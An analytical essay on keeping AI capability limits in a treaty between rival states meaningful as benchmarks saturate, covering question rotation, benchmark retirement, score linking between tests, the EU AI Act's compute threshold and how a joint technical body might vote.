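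The computer controls show that a government can replace both a number and its unit without abandoning the rule. But they are a weaker precedent for a treaty between rivals, because the foreign buyers did not have to agree to the changes. Every change to the threshold in the table was also an increase, which exporters would welcome. A limit on training compute would have to fall. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says such a threshold should ideally keep covering high-risk development as better algorithms reduce the compute that development needs. Each revision would then forbid training runs that were previously allowed.

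### Changing the questions but not the limit

The smallest change the two states could make to their hacking test is to replace some of its networks. They might replace 20 of the hundred every year, keep the new ones secret, and leave the limit at 40. Old flaws would gradually disappear from the test, and a developer could not rely on a model having memorised it. LiveBench already does something similar.

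But new networks may be easier or harder to break into than the ones they replace. Suppose a model broke into 40 of the original hundred. After the first exchange, it breaks into 32 of the 80 that remain and 4 of the 20 new ones, so it scores 36. If every later batch is as hard as the first, the same model will score 20 after five years. The treaty's limit will still be 40, but a model will need much more skill to reach it.

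The verifier can look for this drift by comparing a reference model's success on the old and new networks. In the example, the rates are 40 and 20 per cent, but the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so chance could just barely explain the gap. Using several reference models and larger batches would make the comparison more reliable.

It also matters who writes the new networks. A state whose model is close to the limit would want them to be hard, so that its model scores lower, while its rival would want them to be easy. If both states' models take the same test, a state that writes easy networks also raises its own model's score, which should discourage it from doing so as long as both models are near the limit. The states could each write half of a large pool and draw the year's batch at random. Neither could then choose a favourable batch at the last minute, but each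 could still fill its half of the pool with favourable networks.

### When should a test be retired?

Some tests need more than new questions. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a procedure for withdrawing them. They list seven reasons to do so:

- The test is saturated.
- The test is contaminated.
- The mix of answers is so unbalanced that a model can score well without the ability.
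- Too many of the official answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters or no longer presents a challenge.
- An assumption behind the test no longer holds.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate wrong answers with research on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The research found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined, but in only 6.49 per cent of questions overall. A body that retired tests by question or subject could drop virology and keep the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues call this partial deprecation and recommend it for correctable faults, such as leaked questions. They would usually withdraw the whole test if the task had become irrelevant.

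The procedure begins with a regular assessment. The responsible body then publishes a report with its reasons, a timetable, any replacement benchmark, and instructions for interpreting past results, and notifies the people who rely on the benchmark. The benchmark's developers can appeal, and a review board of independent experts takes part. Governments and industry groups may also start the process themselves, which is important because some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer.

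The proposal includes no numerical cut-offs. San Joaquin and colleagues prefer flexible guidance that develops through precedent, like case law. This suits a research community, but two hostile states have no shared court to set precedents. They would also have opposite interests in each decision. AI companies tend to defend benchmarks that make their models look good, whereas a state under a capability limit would defend tests on which its models score badly.

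The states could choose cut-offs themselves. For example, they might agree to replace a test when an audit finds faults in more than 10 per cent of its tasks. They would then have to replace SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found faults in about 16 per cent of tasks, but could keep MMLU as a whole. A cut-off for saturation would also have to specify the formula, since most benchmarks changed category when Akhtar and colleagues altered one setting in theirs. The audit would still need judges, as the disagreement over SWE-Bench Pro showed, but the states would be arguing about whether individual tasks are faulty and not about how many faults are too many.

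### Converting the old limit to a new test

Once the states replace a test, they need a new limit that means the same as the old one. They can link the two scales by running the same models on both tests, much as seismologists used explosions of known yield. Suppose four reference models get these invented scores:

| Reference model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 10 |
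| C | 50 | 25 |
| D | 65 | 38 |

The old limit of 40 lies halfway between models B and C. The simplest conversion takes the point halfway between their new scores:

10 + (40 − 30)/(50 − 30) × (25 − 10) = 17.5

The verifier could instead fit a straight line through all four models by least squares. The line has a slope of 0.75 and gives a new limit of 18.4. A model that scores 18 on the new test would break the limit under the first conversion and comply under the second. With a hundred networks, a score in this range has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the difference between the methods is small compared with the random error in the score. But the verdict would still depend on the method, so the states should choose one before they see any scores.

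Errors also accumulate if the states replace the test repeatedly. A five-year treaty could easily need four conversions. If each adds an independent standard error of 3 points, together they add 3 × √4, or 6 points. The states could reduce the error by running the original reference models on every new test, but they would have to preserve those models, the harness and suitable hardware.

Even this stops working once the new test is much harder than the old one. Suppose models A to D break into none of the new networks, while every current model scores 99 on the old test and between 30 and 60 on the new one. From the reference models, the states learn only that the old limit corresponds to a new score of about zero. They can't use the current models to work out what an old score of 40 corresponds to, because those models all score 99 on the old test. No model has an informative score on both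 tests, so any formula for converting between them is an extrapolation. The states therefore have to introduce each new test while some models still have middling scores on both, and start work on it well before the old test fails.

Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. In the earlier example, the programming assistant beat the specialist on the outdated test but broke into far fewer current networks. A line through these two models would slope downwards, so a higher score on the old test would imply less skill against current networks. The states then can't calculate an equivalent limit and have to decide again how much skill is too much.

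### Limits that follow the leader

A threshold can avoid conversions if it refers to other models instead of a score. For example, a law might impose duties on every model whose time horizon is at least half that of the best model. This rule would still work after any number of new tests, as long as someone could still rank the models.

But this standard would depend on how a model compares with the best one, not on how dangerous it is. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the best horizon doubles every four months. After eight months the best model is at 64 hours, and the law no longer covers the 16-hour model, although that model can do everything it could before. If it was capable of serious harm, it still is, but the duties no longer apply. The law would also impose unnecessary duties whenever even the best model was harmless.

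A relative limit would be even stranger in a treaty, because a rule that no model may exceed the most advanced one cannot restrain the state that owns that model. The states could instead agree that neither may get more than a certain distance ahead. That might ease the fear of falling behind, but both could still race towards the danger together. Each would also have to reveal its best model so that the verifier could measure the distance.

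The European Union's AI Act combines a relative definition with a fixed threshold. As adopted in 2024, it classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering a list of other criteria.

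Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. It does this through delegated acts, which change specified details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block such an act, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The Act grants that power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless one of them objects.

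This careful compromise lets developers check the number in advance, lets the Commission change it without reopening the Act, and lets two elected or government bodies stop the Commission. But there may be reasons to change the threshold in opposite directions. The Act's definition compares models with the most advanced ones, so as leading developers use more compute, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls further behind, which is a reason to raise the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower it, and the Act mentions such improvements as a ground for amendment. The Commission could therefore justify a change in either direction, depending on how much it wanted to regulate.

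San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Commission's AI Office should also keep a list of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to update the documentation of models on the European market within a period the office sets. The list would complement the compute threshold, because the Act allows benchmarks as one factor in classifying models, and somebody has to decide which ones are still good enough.

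### Who may revise the standard?

All of these methods leave some decisions to a person or a committee. In a treaty, the obvious choice is a technical body with members from both states. If one side controls that body through appointments, money or better access to models, it can skew the standard in its own favour. Without such control, the body may be unable to decide anything.

The voting rule affects which of the two failures is more likely. Suppose a body has six members, and each independently supports a justified revision 90 per cent of the time. If the vote must be unanimous, the revision passes 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). If five votes are enough, it passes 89 per cent of the time. But government appointees rarely vote independently. If two states each appoint three members and instruct them how to vote, either state can block a revision under both rules. Adding a neutral seventh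 member and deciding by simple majority would end the deadlock but make that member the obvious target for pressure.

The default when the body cannot agree may matter more than the voting rule. If the old test stays in force, a state that benefits from its faults only has to keep disagreeing. If the limit lapses, a state that wants to escape it can do the same. The states could instead let a compute limit fall by a factor of three each year unless the body votes otherwise, so that 10²⁵ operations becomes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year. A state that wanted a looser limit would then have to offer something in return. A fixed rate would fit badly in some years, but neither side could gain by staying away from the meeting.

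If two states disagree about which of two tests to use, a neutral expert could pick one state's final proposal without changing it. An extreme proposal would probably lose, so each state would have a reason to make a moderate one. This would work less well if a state thought the stakes were so high that it would rather leave the treaty than accept its rival's test.

### What the parties can agree in advance

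The states cannot write the hacking test of 2030 today, but they can decide how to replace the current one. They could put terms like these in the hacking agreement:

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| When does the test change? | Once a year on a fixed date, or within 60 days if the questions leak |
| How does the verifier score it? | The best result from an agreed list of harnesses; cheating that gets the marked file counts as success |
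| How does the limit carry over? | By one named formula, using at least five reference models that score between 20 and 70 on both tests |
| Which version applies to a model? | The one in force when the verifier receives the model |
| What if the body cannot agree? | The neutral expert picks one of the two final proposals |
| Who decides disputes about a result? | Three experts chosen before the first inspection, within 30 days |

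The rule on versions protects a developer from a sudden change, and San Joaquin and colleagues similarly suggest that readers match old results to the version in use at the time. But if a new test reveals that an approved model is dangerous, the state can keep using the model under the rule. The agreement could require a fresh test after a year, which would give the state time to prepare without exempting the model for good.

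The states cannot use a formula to decide whether a new kind of attack counts as hacking, or whether a score that was alarming when they signed is still alarming, so they would have to negotiate such changes themselves. If the technical body could redefine the ability or lower the limit on its own, a government would be accepting obligations it had never seen, and would probably refuse to sign. Confining the body to tests and conversions makes agreement easier, but some of the most important updates then depend on the two governments being on good terms.

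States could make the hardest decisions gradually. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment described such an approach for nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, while building a network of stations designed to monitor down to 1 or 2. They would review the limit periodically and lower it as the stations proved reliable. For AI, states could start with a limit so high that even a crude test would detect a serious breach, and tighten it only after inspectors from both sides had obtained matching results several times. But if models improve faster than the inspectors do, the early limit would allow the systems the states fear.

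Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps the parties can close quickly, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The weaker systems sometimes failed before they were strengthened. International inspectors at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite them.
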